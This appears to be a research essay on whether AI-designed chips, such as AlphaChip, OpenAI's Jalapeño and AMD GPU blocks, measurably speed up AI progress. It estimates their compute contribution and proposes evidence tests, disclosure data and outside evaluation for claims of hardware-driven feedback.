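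Other researchers disputed the result. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues built their own version of the method for *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) and found that a decades-old search method and a commercial tool usually did better. Igor Markov argued in *The False Dawn* (2023) that Google had not released enough data for outsiders to repeat its comparison. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the rebuilt version was not first trained on earlier chips, as AlphaChip is, and that it used much less compute and stopped training too soon. *Nature* reviewed Google's original paper, kept it and published an addendum.

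Both sides could be right about their own tests. AlphaChip might beat Google's engineers on Google's chips after extensive pre-training, and still lose to a commercial tool on public designs without pre-training. To attribute a gain to AI, we need to know what Google would have used instead. If a commercial tool would have produced an equally good layout, AlphaChip added nothing to the chip, even if its layout was much better than the human one.

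Google has kept using AlphaChip to design its AI chips, called TPUs. In 2024 the company reported that AlphaChip had laid out 10 blocks of the TPU v5e and 25 blocks of a later chip, Trillium. Compared with layouts by Google's own team, it shortened the wires by an average of 3.2 per cent in the v5e and 6.2 per cent in Trillium. Shorter wires save power and time, but these figures don't measure how much faster the whole chip is.

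### AlphaEvolve and a loop that closes weakly

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports both software and hardware improvements made by Google DeepMind's coding agent of the same name. The agent's improved rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. The agent also sped up a piece of low-level code by 23 per cent, which shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. Both count as software gains, even though the scheduling rule has the same effect as buying more machines.

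The hardware gain was a change to an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits, and Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked. But Novikov and colleagues report that the ordinary design tools later made the same improvement independently. The finished circuit would therefore have had it even without AlphaEvolve.

Google's chips nevertheless come closest to completing the whole chain. AlphaChip arranged parts of Trillium, Google made Trillium in volume and trained Gemini 2.0 on it, and AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 models when it simplified the circuit for a later TPU. Every link is present, but there is no sign that AI's contributions had much effect, and Gemini 2.0 would hardly have been noticeably worse if a few blocks of Trillium had had slightly longer wires.

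### Jalapeño's nine months

OpenAI made the most prominent claim about speed when it announced with Broadcom in June 2026 that the Jalapeño chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months. OpenAI (2026) believes this is the fastest development of any chip of its kind, and credits its own models with accelerating "parts of the design and optimization process".

Comparing Jalapeño's nine months with the usual two to three years exaggerates the difference, because the two counts start at different points. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), an account of OpenAI's talk at a chip conference, counts the nine months from the first RTL code. OpenAI already had a concept for the chip in late 2024, about a year before tape-out. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from when OpenAI began hiring the team. A fair comparison is about one year against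 two or three, which is still unusually quick.

Only part of that saving came from AI. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. The engineers were starting afresh, so the chip didn't have to be compatible with older ones, and Broadcom had long experience of turning designs into silicon. The most specific estimate of the time saved comes from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Business Insider's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations that would've taken humans weeks* reports him saying that the models found about twenty improvements that people would have needed another month to find. That month covers only one part of the work, since agents also helped with verification, but it is far less than a year.

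### How much better AI made the chip

OpenAI began using GPT-4o on the circuits of the Jalapeño chip in early 2025. The model's changes to one multiplier cut its area by about 15 per cent and its delay from two clock cycles to one. OpenAI estimates that such changes made the chip's vector unit about 13 per cent smaller and its matrix unit about 10 per cent smaller, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI开始优化自己的“大脑* (2026). In August, Shan and colleagues had reported an OpenAI figure of 8 per cent for the vector unit. OpenAI made the comparison itself, against its own earlier circuits.

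The gains are smaller for larger parts of the chip. In the conference talk, OpenAI reported a 56 per cent improvement in one multiplier circuit, but only a 10 per cent reduction in the area of the matrix unit. That reduction lets designers fit 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11 times as many matrix units into the same space, which would increase the chip's capacity for matrix arithmetic by at most 11 per cent. The speed at which a model running on the chip generates answers would increase by less, because it depends more on memory.

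OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports much larger gains, with the chip doing 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 on three openly available models. These figures measure the whole system, including its architecture, software and newer memory. Even if the extra 11 per cent of arithmetic were fully usable and needed no extra power, it would account for only 16 to 26 per cent of the advantage on a logarithmic scale.

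Jalapeño's measured advantage also depends on which Nvidia chip it is compared with. OpenAI supplied all the numbers, though SemiAnalysis staff watched some of the tests in its laboratory. They consider Nvidia's Rubin a fairer comparison because it uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño and was already shipping. Jalapeño still produced more text per unit of power than Rubin, but roughly the same amount per dollar. It did so without speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts text for a large one to check, so its cost may fall further. But some of its cost advantage comes from Broadcom's lower profit margins. If OpenAI would otherwise have bought Rubin chips, the older Nvidia chips are the wrong baseline for measuring how much compute Jalapeño adds.

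AI also wrote much of the code that runs on the chip. Using its coding agent Codex, OpenAI got three unfamiliar models running fast on Jalapeño within two months. For selected parts of one model, the AI's code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. This code counts as software, but it also shortens the time between receiving a new chip and getting useful work from it, which an analyst who timed only the hardware project would miss.

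### How far Jalapeño has got along the chain

Jalapeño works in the laboratory, but it doesn't yet provide a meaningful share of OpenAI's compute. OpenAI expected a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). SemiAnalysis says the next goal is 100 megawatts of capacity, 1 per cent of the ten gigawatts that OpenAI and Broadcom plan to install by 2029.

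Jalapeño's contribution to better AI is also indirect. OpenAI designed the chip for running finished models and will keep using chips from Nvidia and others for training. Jalapeño could still help by serving customers, which would free other chips for training, or by running the agents that do OpenAI's research. We couldn't see either effect from the number of chips delivered, and would need to know how OpenAI used the freed chips.

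OpenAI describes a "flywheel" in which efficient infrastructure helps produce better models, better products bring in revenue, and revenue pays for more infrastructure. Much of this feedback is economic rather than hardware-driven. OpenAI is already well into designing a second generation of the chip, but the abilities of the models available for that work are due almost entirely to other companies' chips.

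### AMD's circuits and Architect Labs' Redwood

OpenAI's models rewrote the RTL for important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU, which AMD's engineers had already optimised heavily. The best result was a 14 per cent improvement in a combined measure of power, performance and area. Gains on blocks of AMD's next flagship CPU were under 10 per cent. Several reports attribute the 14 per cent gain to OpenAI's chip work, but it was measured on AMD's design, not on Jalapeño. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, presents it as a gain for the GPU design, but 凤凰网 points out that gains in particular blocks don't carry over to a whole chip at the same rate.

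OpenAI estimates that the GPU work took under five months instead of the usual year or so. If that is right, AI saved about seven months on those blocks. The whole GPU would be ready seven months sooner only if every other part of it were also ready that early.

AMD included some of the changes in designs it recently sent for manufacture and is keeping others for later versions. If those chips take as long as Rubin did, they will start shipping around the autumn of 2027. They could then spread widely, because OpenAI alone has agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD GPUs. AMD (2026) expects the first phase to start in the second half of 2026, which is too early to include the new designs.

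Redwood, from the start-up Architect Labs, is a more ambitious use of AI but at an earlier stage. Two people wrote a specification, and the company reports that its AI system designed and verified the entire chip in under two weeks. Redwood now runs language models at 250 megahertz on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. This shows that the logic works, but designs usually run much more slowly on an FPGA than on a chip made for them.

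Architect Labs also reports that Redwood has 3.4 times the performance per watt of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano. It measured the Jetson's performance but estimated Redwood's by projecting from the FPGA to a Samsung manufacturing process. The Jetson is a small computer for robots and other devices, so beating it wouldn't by itself add to the compute that trains leading models, though Architect Labs says engineers could build the design into a larger data-centre chip. If Redwood's schedule still holds once the chip is manufactured, it will be stronger evidence than Jalapeño that AI can shorten chip design, because so few people worked on Redwood.

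### How much compute these gains would add

Suppose that AI makes a whole chip 14 per cent better, which is generous given that AMD's figure covers only the best blocks. Suppose also that this chip makes up a tenth of the fleet. The tenth is an assumption, and no AI-improved chip described above has a published share to put in its place. Total compute then rises by

0.1 × 14% = 1.4%

The fleet grows about 3.3-fold a year anyway. An extra 1.4 per cent is what it normally gains in about four days.

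Now suppose AI leaves the design as it was but gets the chip ready nine months early. Hardware quality rises by about 49 per cent a year, so a chip that arrives nine months early is ahead of what buyers could otherwise get by a factor of

1.49^0.75 = 1.35

If it again makes up a tenth of the fleet, it adds 3.5 per cent to total compute, or about ten days of normal growth. Saving time can therefore matter more than improving the design. The two have the same effect when AI saves about four months, since hardware quality normally rises 14 per cent in that time. If AI saves only the month Brockman mentioned, the gain in compute is 0.3 per cent.

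| What AI achieves | Extra compute | Normal fleet growth in |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the fleet arrives one month early | 0.3% | 1 day |
| Better scheduling, as at Google, across the whole fleet | 0.7% | 2 days |
| A tenth of the fleet is 14% better | 1.4% | 4 days |
| A tenth of the fleet arrives nine months early | 3.5% | 10 days |
| Every chip added in a year is 14% better | 9.8% | 4 weeks |

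The bottom row is larger because, when a fleet grows 3.3-fold in a year, about 70 per cent of its compute at the end of that year is less than a year old. A tenth of the fleet is therefore about a seventh of the compute added that year, which is a large share for a company's first chip.

The 35 per cent lead holds only if nothing else on sale is as good. Jalapeño may not meet that condition, since Rubin was already shipping at about the same cost for the same output. The lead also disappears if the finished design waits nine months for factory space or memory chips, because that delay cancels the time saved in design.

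Releasing one chip early gives a one-time increase in compute, but if AI shortened every design cycle, progress could become permanently faster. If each generation took 15 months instead of 24 and still brought the same improvement, hardware quality would rise by 89 per cent a year instead of 49. But new generations also depend on better manufacturing processes and memory, which improve on their own schedules, so with faster design, generations would probably arrive more often but each bring a smaller improvement.

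We can also estimate how much a better chip would help engineers design the next one. On the figures used earlier for the software loop, tripling training compute adds 7.1 points to the capability index, so 1.4 per cent more compute adds 0.09 of a point. Each point made Anthropic's staff about 9 per cent more productive, though that figure is probably too high. If chip engineers gained as much per point, a chip that was 14 per cent better would make them 0.8 per cent more productive at designing the next one, after a delay of a year or more. This feedback could become much stronger if AI took over whole stages of chip research, because returns to that research have historically been high. At today's scale, the effect would be too small to distinguish from ordinary changes in the number of chips that companies buy.

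### Manufacturing and construction

Larger gains would have to come from making more chips and installing them sooner, because those changes affect the entire fleet. If AI took three months out of the time needed to manufacture chips and build data centres for all of them, the fleet would be where it would otherwise have been three months later. At 3.3-fold growth a year, that means

3.3^0.25 = 1.35

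or 35 per cent more compute. The same percentage in the earlier calculation applied to only a tenth of the fleet.

AI already does some work in chip factories. Before printing a circuit, manufacturers calculate how light will bend around the pattern and correct the pattern to compensate. Nvidia reported in 2024 that generative AI had doubled the speed of its software for this calculation, on top of the gain from moving it to GPUs. That shortens one preparatory step, but an advanced silicon wafer still spends about three months in the factory.

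Manufacturers also use machine learning to find defects and adjust their machines. This could raise the yield, the fraction of chips that work. If a factory's yield rose from 60 to 66 per cent, it would produce 10 per cent more working chips without new buildings. But yields normally rise as engineers gain experience with a new process, and companies rarely publish them, so outsiders can't tell how much AI has contributed.

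Evidence on data centres is thinner, and the best-known result is about running them, not building them. In 2016 DeepMind reported that its AI had cut the energy used for cooling at a Google data centre by up to 40 per cent. Where electricity is the limit, an operator can use the saving to run more chips, but cooling takes only a small part of the power in an efficient data centre. AI can also help with designs and planning documents for construction, though it can't yet deliver an electrical transformer or build a power line.

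A shortage of power also changes which chip improvements are useful. OpenAI has more trouble finding electricity than money or floor space, according to Shan and colleagues. A circuit that does the same work with 14 per cent less power lets such a company run about 16 per cent more of them on the same supply (1 ÷ 0.86). A circuit that is 14 per cent smaller but uses the same power makes the chip cheaper but adds no compute at a site already at its power limit.

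## What to require before crediting a surge to hardware feedback

Today's AI-designed circuits add too little compute to explain a visible surge in capability. But bigger gains may come, and somebody will eventually claim that AI-improved chips caused a surge. No company, government or standards body appears to have published an agreed way to judge such a claim. Chan and colleagues say that defining an intelligence explosion precisely enough to detect one is still a task for future research. OpenAI published its internal figures in September 2026 partly to help the field develop shared measurement standards. Cunningham and colleagues say their model doesn't yet cover hardware research. The tests below come from the studies discussed so far, and no institution has adopted them.

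### Checking that there was a surge

Changing the benchmark, the models or the dates can create the appearance of a surge. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, it estimated how much faster its models' index scores had begun to rise. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that growth was 1.86 times as fast as before if the new trend began with Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. The higher figure covers only two months. If Mythos Preview was simply a larger model than its predecessors, growth could fall back once training compute returned to its trend.

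The result also depends on the measure of capability. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures. For three, the best fit was a faster trend for reasoning models and a slower one for other models. The fourth, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration.

An analyst should choose the tests, models and starting date before looking at the results, and give old and new models the same tools and time. Burtsev defines capability as the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard at fixed prices, so a cut in chip prices doesn't count as an improvement in AI.

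### The four claims, from weakest to strongest

Once the surge looks real, each of the four meanings of "hardware drove it" needs more evidence than the one above it in the table.

| Claim | Evidence that would establish it | Commonest rival explanation | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute contributed to the growth | The same software does better with this year's compute | Better software or data | The new software does just as well with last year's compute |
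| The growth of compute sped up | Several years of records of all chips in use, counted the same way | Compute moved from products to research | Total compute grew at its old rate |
| AI caused that speed-up | An estimate of how much compute there would have been without AI's work or revenue | Investors spent more on human-designed chips | The same chips would have arrived at the same time without AI |
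| The added compute produced AI that improved later chips | AI that had the added compute improves a later chip more than AI that didn't | Better software made the AI better at chip design | AI without the added compute does equally well |

Compute growth is easy to misjudge because companies move chips between uses. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra models to more secure research environments. OpenAI reports that in the following week, in the training work it analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent and those allocated to other models rose by 17 per cent. The rise offset about 85 per cent of the fall, so the total hardly changed. Anyone tracking only one group of models would have seen a sharp fall or a clear rise. Similarly, a company that moves chips from serving customers to research can train much larger models without owning any more compute.

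The combined total for several companies can also accelerate when no single company does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this for revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic made up more of it. The same can happen with chips. If a fleet of 90 units triples each year and a fleet of 10 grows sixfold, their total grows 3.3-fold in the first year and 3.5-fold in the second, although neither fleet has sped up.

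To show that AI caused a real speed-up in compute, an analyst has to say whether it did so by earning money or by doing engineering. Several ordinary causes look similar from outside. Investors may have put in more money, or buyers may have moved to a new chip generation that people designed, as they did with Nvidia's Blackwell. A large delivery may also come from an order placed long before. The order date is a useful check, because revenue from an AI system can't have prompted an order placed before the system existed.

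Better software is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out when crediting a surge to hardware feedback. OpenAI's newer models are better than its older ones at improving small processors, but they differ in training methods as well as compute. We can't conclude from their better scores that added compute was responsible, let alone compute from AI-designed chips.

### Five tests for AI-designed chips

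Chips can't affect a model before they are running, so the timing has to fit. If training takes three months and some testing follows, chips installed in March should begin to affect models released from about July. Agents can use new chips immediately, but their discoveries still take time to reach a model. A surge in early 2027, for example, would come too soon to credit to Jalapeño. Even when the timing fits, it is only weak evidence that a chip caused the surge, since new chips and new models both arrive every few months.

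If better chips caused the surge, last year's model should also run faster or more cheaply on them once engineers have recompiled its code. If only the new model gains, the cause is either better software or software and a chip that produce the gain only in combination. The comparison should use the cost of running the model, not the price charged for it. This test detects better chips but not a larger number of the same chips, and a chip designed entirely by people can also pass it.

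The gain must also be large enough to explain the surge. An analyst should work out how much a gain in one circuit improves the whole chip, and then the whole fleet, and compare the result with the surge. Published results are a poor guide to the typical gain. METR (2026) warns that reports of AI's contributions to research are biased towards successes, and chip companies likewise have reason to announce their best circuits. If a company tries AI on 20 blocks of equal size, improves four of them by 14 per cent and gets nothing from the others, the analyst should use the average gain of 2.8 per cent.

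The counterfactual test compares a chip designed with AI to what engineers would have finished by the same date without it, using their ordinary tools. AlphaEvolve's circuit change for a Google TPU fails this test because the ordinary tools later found the same improvement. A company could run the test by randomly choosing which of several similar blocks its engineers design with AI, which would be cheaper than designing the whole chip twice. This experiment would underestimate AI's effect if engineers copied AI's ideas into the other blocks, and it would miss whatever they did with the time AI saved them.

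Finally, the AI that had the added compute must improve the next design more than an otherwise identical AI without it, given the same tools and human help. Nobody could observe this difference at today's scale, since the gain calculated earlier was only 0.09 of a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the data behind Epoch AI's finding that progress has sped up, the uncertainty interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, about 75 times as wide as that gain is large. For now, the improvement can only be calculated from a model of the feedback loop.

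A chip that passes every test except the return shows that AI's engineering added compute, but not that there is feedback.

### An invented surge

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a developer's software growth rises from threefold to fivefold a year and its compute growth from fourfold to fivefold. Software supplied 70 per cent of the speed-up and compute 30 per cent. During the second year the developer installed a new chip with AI-designed circuits, and now says that AI-designed hardware drove the surge.

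The chips arrived in March and the improved model came out in August, so the timing fits. Last year's model runs 1.5 times as fast on the new chip as on the old one, so the chip really is better. Most of that gain comes from newer memory, however. When engineers take the same starting design through their ordinary tools, the chip they get is nearly as good, and the AI-designed version beats it by 14 per cent. The chip makes up a tenth of the fleet, so AI's work added 1.4 per cent to total compute. Its shares of the speed-up are

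ln 1.014 ÷ ln (5 ÷ 4) = 6 per cent of compute's part

ln 1.014 ÷ ln (25 ÷ 12) = 2 per cent of the whole

Without the AI-designed circuits, compute would have grown 4.93-fold instead of fivefold, and effective compute 24.7-fold instead of 25-fold. The engineers haven't finished the next chip, so there is no evidence of a return. The developer can credit AI's chip work with about 2 per cent of the surge, but can't claim that hardware feedback drove the surge. Even the 2 per cent is uncertain, because if the developer had overcounted its compute and the true growth was 4.9-fold, the error would be larger than AI's whole contribution.

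Other facts would give a different verdict. Each row below changes one of them:

| What AI achieved | Extra compute | Share of compute's speed-up | Share of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the fleet is 14% better | 1.4% | 6% | 2% |
| A tenth of the fleet arrives nine months early | 3.5% | 15% | 5% |
| Every chip added that year is 14% better | 10.9% | 46% | 14% |
| A tenth of the fleet is 14% better, and no other chips could have taken its place | 12.7% | 53% | 16% |
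| All new compute is running just under two months sooner | 25% | 100% | 30% |

In the bottom row, AI would be responsible for the entire speed-up in compute, even if every chip had an ordinary design. An analyst would need records from factories and building sites to establish this. Compute growth would also fall back to fourfold after a year unless AI saved another two months the next year.

Some of the software gains may also have needed the added compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models AI progress with investment in compute also improving algorithms, an effect strong enough to rule out an explosion driven by software alone. But AI-designed chips supplied 6 per cent of the speed-up in compute. Even if we attributed the whole software speed-up to faster growth in compute, these chips would get credit for only 6 per cent of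 the total speed-up, far too little to have driven the surge.

The source of the money matters more in this example. If revenue from AI products paid for the rest of the extra chips, economic feedback supplied 94 per cent of compute's speed-up. If investors paid for them, that part came from AI feedback only if better AI was the reason they invested.

### Testing a claim of software feedback

If the developer claims instead that AI systems doing research drove the surge, that claim has to pass equivalent tests. Software supplied 70 per cent of the surge, but that share covers all software progress, including the work of people.

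Research should speed up after staff adopt a better model, and new algorithms should reach the next model before its scores rise. To check the second condition, the developer can train a model with the new methods on last year's amount of compute. Any gain that appears there didn't need the new chips. The counterfactual is what the same staff would have discovered with the same compute for experiments but without AI. The main rival explanations are more researchers, more compute for experiments, better training data, and a new technique that people would have found anyway.

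The size test depends heavily on how productive AI has made the staff. Suppose that they had no useful help from AI in the first year, that labour is a third of research effort, and that software progress is proportional to effort. If AI then makes staff 1.4 times as productive, effort rises by

1.4^(1/3) = 1.12

or 12 per cent. Without that help, software would have grown 4.2-fold instead of fivefold. AI therefore supplied a third of software's speed-up and 23 per cent of the whole surge, more than ten times as much as the AI-designed chips. If staff became four times as productive, software growth without AI would have been only 2.8-fold, so AI would account for more than the entire speed-up in software. The two productivity figures are the low end of METR's survey and the estimate by Anthropic's staff, so the evidence available today would support either verdict.

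The return is easier to test for software than for chips. A developer can give successive models the same research problems, with the same staff and compute, and see whether each model raises the pace by more than the last. Burtsev argues that a diagnosis needs estimates from successive development cycles, which also show how quickly further progress is getting harder. With cycles of about three months, a developer could collect four estimates a year.

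### When a joint gain is the right answer

Sometimes a gain can't be honestly divided between software and compute. Epoch AI points out that, as reasoning models spread, developers began using more compute per answer, relying more on reinforcement learning and having models write out their reasoning, all within the same few months. Crediting the whole gain to either software or compute would ignore the other's contribution.

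"Joint, not separable" is the right label for a gain when tests show that it appears only with both improvements, or when the new model can't run on the old chips and no smaller version is a fair substitute. If the developer could test the improvements separately but hasn't, "not measured" is more accurate, because "joint" is a finding about how the gain arose. Even a joint gain isn't evidence of hardware feedback if people designed the chips.

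### Acting before the proof is complete

Crediting hardware feedback too early could lead a government to restrict new chips when software is driving the surge. Because people expect hardware feedback to take years, the government might also think it had more time than it did.

Waiting for proof has drawbacks too. METR describes acceleration in capabilities as a lagging measure, because it appears only after a developer has built the better model. A loop can also start to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible. The delay is especially long for chips. A design that engineers send to the factory at the end of 2026 would ship in volume between late 2027 and late 2028. Training a model on the chips would take another three months or more, and designing the next chip would take one to three years. The return test could therefore give its first result between about early 2029 and early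 2032.

A software explosion could be over by then. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI fully automated its own research and returns stayed at the central historical estimates. Progress might also accelerate substantially before full automation, a possibility that METR found missing from the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

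A government doesn't need the same certainty to act as a researcher needs to publish a cause. Let p be the probability that a self-sustaining loop is under way, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. Acting early is worthwhile if

p × M > (1 − p) × F

If missing a real loop would be ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. A false alarm does little harm when the response is a measure such as mandatory reporting, outside evaluation or emergency planning, so weak evidence can justify these. Restricting chip production because of a false alarm would do much more harm, so it requires evidence of how large the feedback is and what would have happened without it. Chan and colleagues similarly recommend preparing policies in advance and activating them as evidence comes in.

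A chip design reaches the factory many months before the chips add any compute, so an outsider who knew what AI had contributed to each finished design could estimate the coming gain in advance.

### What companies would have to publish

Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could measure and share. The first seven rows below come from that list, which is mainly about the software loop. The other five are additional data that the hardware tests would need.

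| Data | Who has it | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train each model since 2024, including training after the main run | AI developers | How much progress is left to credit to software |
| Algorithmic efficiency at several scales | AI developers | Which software gains need more compute |
| Compute used for experiments and for running AI on research | AI developers | Whether chips moved between uses |
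| Research staff, by role and seniority | AI developers | Whether more people explain faster progress |
| Research spending, with an index of input prices | AI developers | How fast real research effort is growing |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | AI developers | AI's direct part in software progress |
| Revenue, and how financing responds to better AI | AI developers | The strength of economic feedback |
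| Chips in use, with dates of order and installation | AI developers and cloud companies | Timing, and old orders |
| Every block on which engineers tried AI, with the result from ordinary tools | Chip designers | Size and counterfactual |
| Dates of each design stage, and engineers' hours | Chip designers | Time saved by AI |
| Factory output, yields and production times | Chip manufacturers | Gains outside chip design |
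| Results of successive AI models on the same chip tasks | Chip designers and AI developers | Return |

Research spending can't be compared between years without a price index, and Cunningham and colleagues note that no existing index fits, because compute gets cheaper quickly while wages don't. Suppose spending doubles and is split equally between staff and compute. If wages rise by 10 per cent and the price of compute falls by a third, real research effort has grown 2.3-fold. Using the twofold rise in spending instead would overstate how productive each unit of research was.

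Companies also have reasons to keep such data private. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Growth rates and shares would reveal less than the methods behind them. For example, a company could report that AI-designed chips supplied 3 per cent of its compute while revealing little about their circuits. If it also published the average gain per chip, that would be enough for a rough size test.

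OpenAI supports requiring companies to publicly track how much of the work of improving AI is done by AI itself. Chan and colleagues want standardised reports to governments and outside auditors, because current reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report.

### Who could check the figures

Outsiders can already check part of a hardware claim. Epoch AI's sales estimates help them check timing, and a firm such as SemiAnalysis can check reach by running a known model on a new chip. Checking the counterfactual and the return takes records from inside companies. Anthropic says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring it requires direct evidence from within the companies.

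METR's work at Anthropic from August to October 2026 is the best example so far of an outside team getting such evidence. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Even with this access, METR remained very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3-fold or threefold.

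The access nevertheless changed what the public could learn. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the document made this claim with less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two, which it described as more likely too high than too low, but it still called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

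METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have settled the size of the speed-up.

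Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require some AI companies to host evaluators, and compare this to how US agencies supervise nuclear power plants and banks. To check for hardware feedback, the evaluators would also need a chip designer's records, including rejected designs and the results from ordinary tools. Google and OpenAI would be the easiest to start with, because each designs chips and also trains the AI that helps design them. Evaluators there could follow a chip from the first change AI makes to its circuit through to the model that works on the chip's successor. They would need only the manufacturing records from another company.
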